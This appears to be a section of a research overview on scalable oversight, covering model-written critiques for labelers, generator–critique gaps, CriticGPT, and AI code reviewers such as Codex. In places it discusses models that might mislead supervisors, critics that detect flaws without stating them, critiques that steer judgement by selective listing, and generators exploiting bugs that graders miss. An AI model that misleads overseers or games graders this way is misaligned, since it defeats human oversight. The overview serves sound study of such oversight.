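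The sample was small and the task unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, but a larger study on another platform, Prolific, gave a similar estimate of about a third. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, who reported it in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), also tested ways to discourage the practice on 720 workers. Directly asking them not to use models, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it, reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking them to use their own words had little effect. The machine-written summaries kept more of the important keywords than the human ones, 40% against 31%, but were more alike. They might suit a developer who just wants good summaries, but not one who wants to know how people summarise.

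Later estimates vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in mid-2025 and flagged respondents who admitted using a model or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8% on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, though some of the Mechanical Turk figure may reflect careless or coordinated respondents rather than model use. When they asked Prolific respondents not to use AI, they flagged nobody. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste reduced suspected use, but 29% of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

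Researchers often don't know what to do about this. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey. Of the 155, 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 of those had noticed answers written by models. Most of the 44 excluded such answers from their data, but 14% included at least some without treating them differently. Nearly two-thirds treated unusually fast work as a warning sign, but Xu and Malkin's suspected model users were slower than everyone else, taking a median of ten minutes compared with six.

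These studies concern written answers, and their percentages may not apply to labelers who compare outputs. A labeler who asks a chatbot which answer is better then only has to click a button, which leaves no pasted text to detect. The damage could also be greater than the share of such labelers suggests. If each of five labelers has a one-in-three chance of copying the same model's verdict, at least three will copy it on 21% of items, and that verdict will win the majority vote. *JABER* (2026) warns that quality checks which assume independent judgements can mistake such agreement for strong evidence that a label is correct.

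## Models that write critiques for labelers

A critique is a written claim that an output has a particular flaw, such as a summary leaving out the end of a story. The labeler checks whether the claim is true and decides how much the flaw matters. Confirming a flaw usually takes less work than finding it, as with the "/safedir" bug, but the amount of work saved depends on the flaw.

### Which flaws are easy to check

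Critiques are well suited to pointing out missing facts. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary of the setting of a story about a king places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique reads, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The story ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve", so a labeler can confirm the critique from one line. Without the critique, the labeler would have to read the whole story while thinking about what the summary lacks. People aren't very good at this. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who checked models' reasoning about moral questions detected omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts.

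Critiques save less work when the flaw is spread over the whole output. Saunders and colleagues' model wrote that a summary about measures against the coronavirus "contains a lot of unnecessary information". To check this, a labeler has to decide which parts of the summary are necessary, which is most of the work of judging it unaided. A labeler marked this critique as helpful but rejected a more specific one, which said that a Navy hospital ship was irrelevant to the question. Labelers may find it easier to agree with a vague critique than to check it.

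Sometimes people can't settle whether a flaw that a critique points out is real. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), researchers rated critiques of arguments by hand under a detailed rubric and still considered the ratings partly subjective. A critique can also raise a question as hard as the original one. Saunders and colleagues give the example of an objection to a plan to solve climate change, which may depend on complex economics, which may depend on predictions about the climate.

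A critique can also be false but plausible. A false objection that the labeler can test does little harm beyond wasting time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied models as judges and found that some rejected correct answers because of fabricated objections. The paper attributes differences between tasks to how easily a judge can verify a claim. An invented rule for a puzzle is hard to make convincing because it has to fit several worked examples, but an invented account of what a program does can easily convince a judge who doesn't run it.

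Labelers differ in how often they accept false objections. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), researchers planted false error marks among those shown to people rating translations. On average, the raters removed most of the false marks, but a minority often left them in place. Developers could use the same test to choose labelers who will work with model-written critiques.

Even a careful labeler will accept some false critiques if there are enough of them. Suppose a labeler wrongly accepts each false critique with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If a critic writes eight critiques of a flawless answer, the chance that the labeler accepts at least one is

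1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57

This risk grows as models improve, because more of their answers have no real flaw for the critic to find.

### The first large experiment

Saunders and colleagues tested model-written critiques at OpenAI two years before the company published its work on CriticGPT. Their labelers wrote questions about short stories, Wikipedia articles and news. Each question called for a summary of one aspect of the text, such as why US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo wanted a more limited view of human rights.

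The researchers trained one model jointly on six tasks: answering a question, assessing whether an answer contains a flaw, writing a critique of the answer, assessing whether a critique is valid and helpful, improving an answer with a critique, and improving an answer without one. Because the same model did every task, the critic was as capable as the generator, so any information the model had about an answer's mistakes should also have been available when it wrote critiques.

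The models learned all of this by imitating labelers' examples, which the researchers collected in rounds. Labelers first wrote summaries, then critiqued summaries written by a model, and then judged critiques written by a model. The final training set for these summaries included about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of whether a critique was helpful.

In the main experiment, labelers read a summary and wrote as many critiques of it as they could, with no time limit. Half of them worked alone, and the other half also saw eight critiques from the model, minus any duplicates. These critiques were sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was, which appeared beside it. Labelers could copy a critique with one click and then edit it.

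Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a labeler wrote both an honest one and a misleading one with a serious flaw that would be hard to spot. Each summary had two conditions, with and without help, and a different labeler took each of the six conditions. None of these six labelers had seen the text before.

The misleading summaries let the researchers tell real flaws from false ones. The labeler who wrote each summary also recorded its intended flaw, then checked whether the other labelers had found it and whether their other critiques were valid.

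| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found (misleading summaries) | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary (misleading summaries) | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques judged valid (misleading summaries) | 73% | 71% |
| Summaries with at least one critique (model's summaries) | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating out of 7 (model's summaries) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The rise from 27% to 45% is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is the strongest result in the paper because it doesn't depend on whether assisted labelers became too willing to find fault. But labelers who saw eight critiques still missed the intended flaw more than half the time.

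The share of valid critiques hardly changed, so labelers didn't simply accept everything the model suggested. But because they wrote more critiques in total, they wrote more invalid ones, about 0.39 per summary with help and 0.23 without, based on the figures in the table. Help therefore added roughly two valid critiques for each extra invalid one.

Most of the additional critiques were about minor flaws, but labelers also reported more flaws that were major or critical. The model tended to point out missing information, and it sometimes focused on trivial details. For one summary of Pompeo's views, all five distinct critiques were about the word "principals", which should have been "principles", and one wrongly proposed adding an "l".

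Labelers with model assistance relied heavily on the model's wording. They copied about as many critiques from the model as unassisted labelers wrote in total, and they edited only 15.3% of the copied ones. They also found slightly more valid critiques of flaws other than the intended one (0.24 per summary, compared with 0.18 for unassisted labelers), but the difference is within the margin of error.

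Model critiques did not noticeably slow labelers down. In an earlier trial, labelers found an average of 0.74 critiques in 6.3 minutes without help, 1.06 in 5.8 minutes with four model critiques, and 1.31 in 6.3 minutes with eight. Adding quotations that supported each critique saved a little under a minute but didn't help labelers find more flaws. Simply highlighting words that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

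Training usually needs comparisons between answers, and the evidence that critiques help with these was weaker. Before the main experiment, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques helped a single labeler choose the better of two answers, using the combined judgement of five unassisted labelers as the reference. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly. Model-written critiques made comparisons faster, but the small improvements in accuracy could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped this design because it needed too much labeling to show an effect. The reference may also have hidden some of the benefit, because five unassisted people can all miss the same flaw.

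Another result casts some doubt on the idea that critiques are easier to judge than answers. Labelers agreed on which of two critiques was more helpful about 75% of the time, which is about as often as they agreed when comparing two answers. However, agreement isn't the same as accuracy, and two valid critiques may be hard to rank even if each is easy to check.

The task was also fairly easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that people understood such summaries well, needed only about ten minutes to evaluate one, and were at least as capable as the models. The critic had learned from the same pool of labelers it later helped. Its critiques probably helped mostly by making people more thorough, and the experiment can't show whether a critic would help labelers who lack the knowledge to judge an output.

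### Noticing a flaw and stating it

A critic is useful only if it can explain what is wrong with an answer. A model might give a bad answer a low score but write a critique that misses the reason. Saunders and colleagues proposed measuring this by comparing a model's ability to generate good answers, to discriminate between good and bad ones, and to write critiques that reveal which are bad. They call the differences between these abilities generator-discriminator-critique gaps.

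To compare generation, discrimination and critique on the same scale, the researchers measured how good an answer each ability produces. For generation, they took the average quality of a single answer. For discrimination, the model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers kept the one it rated less likely to contain a flaw. For critique, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how valid and severe the critiques were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less severe critique.

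This is called best-of-two selection, and it has an advantage over measuring how often the model correctly detects flaws. A model can score well on flaw detection by recognising which questions are hard, but that doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

Suppose a model writes a good answer 60% of the time. Two independent answers are both good 36% of the time, both bad 16% of the time, and mixed 48% of the time. Selection matters only for the mixed pairs. If a method picks the good answer from a mixed pair with probability q, the final answer is good with probability

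0.36 + 0.48 × q

Picking from a pair at random gives a good answer 60% of the time, the same as generating a single answer. Suppose the model's flaw score picks the good answer in 80% of mixed pairs. The final answer is then good 74.4% of the time, so the gap between generating and discriminating is 14.4 percentage points.

Now suppose that the model's critique of the bad answer reveals its flaw only 30% of the time. In the other 70% of mixed pairs, the person sees no valid critique of either answer and has to guess, so q is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65. The final answer is then good 67.2% of the time. This is 7.2 points better than a single answer but 7.2 points worse than choosing by the model's own score, which detects some flaws that the critiques don't reveal.

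In the real experiment, choosing an answer by score and choosing one by critique both generally beat taking a single answer. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise them improved faster. On summaries, however, the score remained better than the critiques, by about the same margin from the smallest model to the largest. Showing a person eight critiques of each answer instead of one helped, but seemed to fall short of the score. When Saunders and colleagues had the model choose between honest and misleading summaries, its flaw score again did better than its estimate of how helpful its best critique was, however many critiques it wrote.

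The score also beat the critiques on a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. The critique method has an advantage in this comparison because someone checks every critique but not the score. A model that writes critiques can therefore gain from guessing at flaws.

The gap on summaries doesn't prove that the model detected a specific flaw and left it out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues point out that a score could rely on indirect clues. For example, the model might recognise a careless labeler's writing style and predict that the summary has a flaw without identifying the flaw, so it would have nothing more to state in a critique.

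### Why the gap matters

If a model's score reflects flaws that its critiques omit, labelers will approve answers with those flaws, and training will teach the generator to keep producing them. OpenAI considered this problem especially important for models that might try to mislead their supervisors. An equally capable critic should point out what labelers would overlook in such a model's answers, but it can't do this if it is unable to explain the flaws it detects.

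One reason to train on critiques, rather than directly on the score, is that critiques could correct mistakes that all the labelers share. The score is only as good as the labels behind it. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. Labelers would mark code containing it as safe, and a model trained on their labels would learn to do the same. A critic might still describe the vulnerability, because it has learned what kinds of problem people can confirm once they read about them. They call this argument speculative, and it fails for any vulnerability that the critic can't explain.

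### Newer measurements

More recent work suggests that current models can often name the flaws they notice, at least in short technical documents. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published machine learning papers and used a model to introduce one methodological flaw into a copy of each. A typical description was about 1,050 words long, and the edit changed about 2% of the text. Models then had to choose the sounder of the two designs, and the best did so correctly in both orders of presentation on 78–79% of the 1,858 pairs.

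The researchers examined 8,781 cases in which a model had chosen correctly in one order but not the other, to check whether the correct choice was luck. Another model compared the reasoning behind the correct choice with a description of the planted flaw. In 85.5% of cases, the reasoning identified the flaw and correctly explained why it was a problem. In nearly all the rest, it pointed to the right part of the design but gave a different reason. The share of cases in which the reasoning correctly explained the planted flaw ranged from about 74% to 93% between models, and was generally higher for the more capable ones.

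These figures look better than the 2022 results but measure something different. The models had to write out their reasoning before choosing, so they had little chance to notice a flaw without stating it. They could also compare the flawed design with a sound one, which showed them where to look. When models scored each design separately, accuracy fell by 4 to 19 percentage points.

Ebadian and colleagues also found the opposite problem, where a model identifies the flaw but still chooses the flawed design. One model identified that a design leaked information it shouldn't have, but approved of this because the leak was "explicitly disclosed which is preferable to an unspecified procedure". Others excused a flaw as standard practice. A critic with this weakness might list the decisive flaw among several trivial ones, leaving the labeler to work out which one mattered. Saunders and colleagues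 similarly suspected that their own model's helpfulness score favoured petty critiques over serious ones. Sorting critiques by severity may help. On a harder subset of the pairs, models chose better when Ebadian and colleagues gave them separate reviews of both designs that grouped the problems into critical, notable and minor.

People find it hard to judge severity too. Ebadian and colleagues had reviewers with graduate training in machine learning check 210 pairs, and the reviewers judged 44 invalid or ambiguous. In most of those 44, the reviewers agreed that the edit had changed the method but not that it had made the experiment clearly worse.

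*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) compares what small models write with their internal activity. The researchers inserted wrong intermediate results into arithmetic problems and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect them. Given one corrupted problem and one clean one, the probe ranked the corrupted one higher more than 98% of the time in every model tested. When asked how confident they were, the models gave one of two values, and they were wrong about equally often with either. Although the probe detected the inserted errors, it could barely predict whether a model's final answer would be wrong.

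*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar advantage for internal signals. On 200 problems, a probe rated a wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a correct one 95% of the time, compared with 82% for a method that has the model solve each problem five times and checks whether the answers agree. The paper compared the two methods on a small model, and results on other models varied.

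The gap between generating and discriminating has persisted in larger models. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models need less exposure to a fact to recognise whether a statement of it is true than to produce the fact themselves. It found the same pattern in leading commercial models. The gap was wider in models trained by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. But recognising a false statement is different from explaining to a labeler what is wrong with it, and neither this work nor the probe experiments had people check written critiques.

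### Critiques that steer judgement

A critic model influences a labeler's judgement through which flaws it mentions. It can make a good answer look bad by listing eight small but real faults, or make a bad answer look acceptable by leaving out the one serious fault, particularly if the labeler assumes the list is thorough. Checking each criticism doesn't protect against this, because they may all be true.

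Saunders and colleagues' results don't rule out that the critiques steered labelers somewhat. Assisted labelers rated the model's summaries 4.9, compared with 5.6 from unassisted labelers, and no independent rating showed which was closer to the truth. Unassisted labelers were probably too generous, given how many of the intended flaws they missed in the misleading summaries. But if many of the extra critiques were trivial, part of the drop may have been an overcorrection.

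When a model is wrong, showing people its reasons can mislead them more than showing only its judgement. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, people who saw a wrong model's evidence, reasoning and judgement had less than half the odds of labeling correctly that unassisted people had. Seeing only the wrong judgement had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Critiques that just list flaws may be less risky than this kind of help, which argued for a judgement.

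In scientific peer review, model-written critiques have both helped experts and made more work for them. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged model-written reviews of papers from Nature journals. Some reported that the model had found a major problem that every human reviewer had missed. One thought the models were very good on technical matters but wrote that human reviewers made points "that can only come from years of experience". *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at a large AI conference. Participants valued the thoroughness of the model's reviews but complained of nitpicking, factual errors and excess text that created extra work.

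*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, October 2026) gives a small example of what steering might look like. The study used a paper that a machine learning conference had rejected after its reviewers scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. ChatGPT wrote a detailed critique without giving a score. Four newly recruited researchers read the critique and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, the scores just below and just above the conference's acceptance threshold. All four found this easier than ordinary reviewing, but only two opened the paper.

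Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique, which listed many strengths and weaknesses, may have anchored everyone's scores near the middle. The study can't establish this because it used one paper and one critique, had no group that scored the paper without help, and didn't use the original reviewers. The researchers had also picked the paper partly because its reviewers disagreed so much, so a new group would probably have disagreed less even without the critique. If half of all reviewers would give a borderline paper a 5 or a 6 without help, four reviewers would all do so one time in sixteen. The two people who didn't read the paper may have chosen a cautious score because they had little information.

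It is also unclear whether closer agreement made the scores worse, because nobody knows what score the paper deserved. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to score the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8, so the four people evidently weren't just repeating the model's judgment. A proper test would use many papers and show the critiques to a random half of the reviewers. It would also give different reviewers different critiques of the same paper, to see whether their scores depend on the paper or the critique.

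## Critics for code, from the laboratory to daily use

The critic that Saunders and colleagues trained in 2022 learned by imitating labelers, and it worked on short summaries that labelers could have judged without help. OpenAI trained its next critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF and tested it on code from ChatGPT's training data, where experienced reviewers often miss bugs. By late 2025, a different OpenAI model, the Codex reviewer, was checking every proposed change to the company's own code. OpenAI built CriticGPT to improve labels, but the Codex reviewer helps programmers decide whether to accept a change, so its success is only indirect evidence that critics improve labels.

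### Training on planted bugs

A contractor ranking two critiques of a program has to know which complaints are true and what both critiques missed. McAleese and colleagues made this easier by having contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. In one example, a function made n separate empty lists. The contractor replaced this with a shorter expression that looks equivalent but repeats a single list n times, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them.

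Contractors could run an existing critic on the altered code, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this, but the bugs became noticeably harder to find.

The contractor then ranked three model-written critiques of the altered code along with their own description of the bug. They also rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, and whether it contained trivial or invented ones. The researchers fitted a reward model to the overall rankings and trained the critic with reinforcement learning to write critiques that scored well.

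Contractors ranked critiques more reliably when the bug was known, because they had something definite to look for. They agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. They often disagreed about which critique was better when they were comparing critiques of ordinary low-rated answers without a bug description. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent rankings had produced a worse reward model. Planting bugs also ensured that most of the programs used in training had a serious flaw.

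The drawback is that people plant different bugs from the ones models produce. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. CriticGPT also learned not to report many types of error that were rare among planted bugs, even though ChatGPT made them in practice.

### Trading length against false claims

A critic that lists more problems catches more bugs but also makes more false claims. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that the critic reports. Suppose a program has four bugs and a critique lists five problems, three of them real. Its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. If the critic lists three more problems and one of them is the fourth bug, recall rises to 100% but precision falls to 50%.

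McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search. CriticGPT's critiques consist of passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. The search makes the critic begin a quotation, so it has to find something to criticise, and generates four versions of the comment. It keeps the two versions that the reward model scores highest, extends each in four ways, and repeats this until there have been four rounds. This gives 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques, from which the search picks the one with the highest value of

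reward model score + m × number of quoted passages

Each comment adds m to a critique's score. Suppose that before this addition, a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With m at 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With m at 0.3, the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. Developers can therefore adjust the critic by changing m, without retraining it. In most of the experiments, CriticGPT used a setting that produced four comments on average.

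McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would produce the best training labels, because it was too expensive to collect a separate set of assisted labels for each setting and train on it.

### What CriticGPT caught

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who were paid to review the same code, and so did ChatGPT when prompted only to write a critique. Contractors who compared critiques without knowing their source preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think some people could outperform these models, but the contractors were typical of those who labeled ChatGPT's training data.

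The critiques also revealed bugs that a simple score missed, which did not happen in Saunders and colleagues' experiment with summaries. The researchers trained classifiers to detect whether someone had altered a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

Another test used answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem with an answer, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When other contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

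The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so the critic didn't necessarily find four times as many bad answers in the whole dataset. If it flagged a quarter of the answers, the downgrades would be 6% of the total, the same as with an unaided second look, though people would have reviewed only a quarter as many answers. Some of the 24% may also be mistakes, because reviewers sometimes accept invented problems.

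On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time, according to McAleese and colleagues' full results. Their summary gives a figure of 63% for the comparison with humans, while OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives 63% for the comparison with ChatGPT, as do press reports that repeated it. Both are correct, since the two rates round to the same number.

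The critics' advantage over people was smaller on natural bugs than on planted ones, partly because the researchers took the natural bugs from programs in which an earlier labeler had already noticed a clear problem. This excluded the bugs that people tend to miss.

### What people added to the critic

The announcement also states that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means that a second contractor preferred the assisted person's critique to the unassisted person's in 60.4% of comparisons. The figure doesn't measure how often assistance led to a correct judgement.

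Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote much more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and they included fewer trivial or invented problems than CriticGPT did by itself. McAleese and colleagues regard this as a real benefit of teamwork, because CriticGPT alone did not achieve as good a combination of comprehensiveness and accuracy at any search setting.

However, people working with CriticGPT wrote critiques that were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, so they helped mainly by removing bad comments. Raters also didn't clearly prefer the teams' critiques to CriticGPT's. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unassisted people 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the teams' critiques, and the margins of error overlap.

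Removing false claims is still useful when the critiques inform training labels. But these results give little reason to expect the person to find a bug that the critic missed.

### From better critiques to a better model

In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the critiques and assumed that catching more problems would lead to better labels. They also tested labeling accuracy directly, using pairs of solutions to difficult programming-contest problems. In each pair, one solution passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution without running the code. Showing them a critique of each solution had no significant effect on their accuracy.

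McAleese and colleagues think they gave the critic too little computing power. They had sampled ChatGPT many times to find correct solutions to such hard problems, but generated only one critique per solution, with an early critic and no search. A stronger critic might have helped, but a critic that makes reviews more comprehensive evidently doesn't always help people choose the right answer.

The researchers also didn't test whether better labels produce a better model. They would have had to train one model on labels from assisted contractors and another on labels from unassisted ones, then compare the two models' code. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would improve the trained model. They note that the assumption could fail if critics remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones.

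### The Codex reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) describes the reviewer built into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT. The new reviewer comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code repository. Programmers usually need approval before they can merge them.

CriticGPT received a question and a short answer. Many earlier code reviewers received only the lines that a change added or removed, but a change that looks correct by itself can break code elsewhere. OpenAI let the Codex reviewer search the whole repository and run code to check for suspected bugs. In an evaluation of GPT-5, these abilities helped the model catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. Additional training for code review improved the results further.

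Programmers see the same limitation in their own tools. In *Level Up!*, a study of AI-driven code review practices (2026), 32% of developers said AI comments were incorrect because the tool lacked unwritten project knowledge, and 28% said it lacked code or documents outside the pull request.

OpenAI put precision before recall because programmers stop reading a tool that is often wrong. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to show a comment only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, its value is

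p × cost saved − cost of checking − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has probability p of identifying a real bug. Checking the comment takes 5 minutes, catching a real bug saves 60 minutes of later work, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes. Showing the comment then saves an average of 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) minutes, or 70p − 15. It is worth showing if p is above 15/70, or about 21%. When p is 50%, it saves an average of 20 minutes, and when p is 10%, it loses an average of 8.

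If checking takes the same amount of time, a comment about a spelling mistake that saves only 3 minutes isn't worth showing even if it is certainly correct. The time needed to check a comment matters just as much. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the report, Trębacz recalls dismissing a Codex comment and discovering only after an hour's work that it was right. If checking takes 60 minutes, a comment about a bug that would take up 60 minutes is never worth showing, but one about a bug that would take up ten hours is worth showing above about 11% confidence.

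Trębacz was checking a comment on familiar code. OpenAI also hired experienced engineers to judge the reviewer's comments, but they found it hard to tell which were correct when they didn't maintain the code. Contractors who label training data usually don't maintain the code either.

### Why a training grader needs different settings

Developers also use automatic checks to score code while a model is in training. Trębacz and colleagues argue that these checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms, because no programmer has to read the alarms and the model can exploit any kind of bug that the checks always miss. The checks can also use additional information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the programmer intended.

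Predictable false alarms still do harm in training, because a generator that learns to avoid them may write overly cautious or oddly styled code. OpenAI therefore treats reviewing code for people as a separate training task, although the same model writes and reviews the code.

A critic that helps labelers has some of the requirements of both a critic for programmers and a training grader, because its false alarms waste a person's time and the flaws it misses can affect training. Neither the utility formula, which counts programmers' time, nor the settings of a training grader suits labeling without changes.

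### Evidence from daily use

By October 2025, the Codex reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Within OpenAI, authors changed the code after 52.7% of comments.

These rates show that programmers often find the comments useful, but they don't measure precision. A programmer may ignore a correct comment about a minor problem, or make an unnecessary change because it is quicker than arguing. The rates also don't count bugs that the reviewer missed. This omission matters most when Codex reviews its own code, because it may overlook the same mistakes it made when writing the code. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught known issues more consistently in human-written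 code than in Codex's code, and that its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing power.

They found that checking code can take much less computation than writing it. The reviewer found a large share of the serious issues in a test set using a small fraction of the computation spent on writing the code. But the set contained only issues that an earlier model had raised and people had confirmed, so it couldn't test whether the reviewer would find bugs that the earlier model and the people had both missed.

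Two companies have checked whether an AI reviewer would have prevented past failures. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) reports that Datadog, which makes monitoring software for computer systems, ran Codex on old pull requests that had contributed to incidents. Engineers thought its comments would have made a difference in about 22% of the incidents, although people had approved all the changes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic found its own reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

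People really missed these bugs, so they are better evidence than the natural bugs in the CriticGPT experiments. But Datadog's engineers already knew what had gone wrong when they judged the comments. In an ordinary review, the decisive comment might have been one of several, and a busy programmer could have dismissed it. Neither result shows how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised on harmless changes.

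### Precision in newer reviewers

In March 2026, Anthropic released a code reviewer that uses several agents to look for bugs and others to check their findings before a programmer sees them. After the company adopted it, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). Reviews cost $15–25 on average, enough to pay a person for 30 to 50 minutes at $30 an hour. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but some probably ignored wrong comments without marking them.

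A benchmark from the makers of a competing tool gives much lower figures. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared reviewers' comments with a reference set of 1,505. Codex had a precision of 28% and a recall of 5%. Two configurations of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a recall of 23–29% but a precision of 7–8%. Under the assumptions above, the average Codex comment would save about 5 minutes, and the average comment from those Claude Code configurations would lose about 10. The benchmark probably understates both tools' precision, because it counts a comment as wrong if it reports a real bug missing from the reference set.

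Precision also depends on how much of the code is faulty. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six model reviewers on short functions. When the reviewers also had to explain faults and propose fixes, an estimated 34.7% of their rejections would be false alarms if one function in ten were faulty, and 12.1% if three in ten were. These figures imply that the reviewers rejected correct functions about 6% as often as faulty ones. At that ratio, about 74% of rejections would be false alarms if one function in fifty were faulty. As generators improve and write fewer faulty functions, critics therefore have to improve too to keep the same precision.

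The estimate depends on the reference labels, rising from 34.7% to 59.2% with another set. Repeating the review corrected only 28 of 167 false alarms, in which a reviewer had rejected a correct program.

Developers can also improve a reviewer by writing down what it should look for. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, July 2026) describes rules that programmers store alongside their code. One rule protects the name of an internal message that another OpenAI product listens for. Renaming the message looks harmless, and the code still compiles, but the other product would stop receiving it. In tests with planted rule violations, Codex found 98% of the problems it was required to find when it had the rules and 58.3% when it didn't. Broad rules produced many unnecessary comments, so Srikanth recommends a few narrow ones that also state what a programmer may safely do.

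### When people rely on a clean review

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. In the talk, Trębacz says that people at OpenAI have already begun to rely on the reviewer this way, though the number of problems that get through doesn't yet suggest serious harm.

An AI reviewer can also approve a mistake. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the written instructions that programmers give to coding agents. Even AI reviewers that wrote detailed comments caught less than 4% of the problems that people had raised. One set of instructions mentioned an old directory that didn't exist, and the AI reviewer praised its "correct folder structure". A programmer who trusted that review would have been less likely to find the mistake than one who had seen no review. Such instructions are harder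 to test than code, so AI reviewers may do better on ordinary programs.

Programmers have less time to catch these errors as models write more code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code those agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

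Some teams no longer require a person to approve every change. When Anthropic released its reviewer in March 2026, it stressed that approval remained a human decision. By October, the Claude Code team was routing changes by risk, using a classifier to decide whether each one needed approval from two people, one person or nobody (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). Some parts of the code always require a person's approval, and unresolved findings from the AI reviewer block a change.

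From June to September, the number of changes merged by the Claude Code team more than doubled, while the share that it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have undone 20% more changes in total. The reviewer may not account for the whole drop in the share, because the team also uses automatic tests and gradual releases, and the models that write the code may have improved. The measure also doesn't count changes with undiscovered bugs as failures.

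### Whether critics are used to label training data

OpenAI wrote in its 2024 announcement that it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT-like models" into the process people use to label its training data. More than two years later, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was "no documented case" of frontier AI labs using scalable oversight protocols in production.

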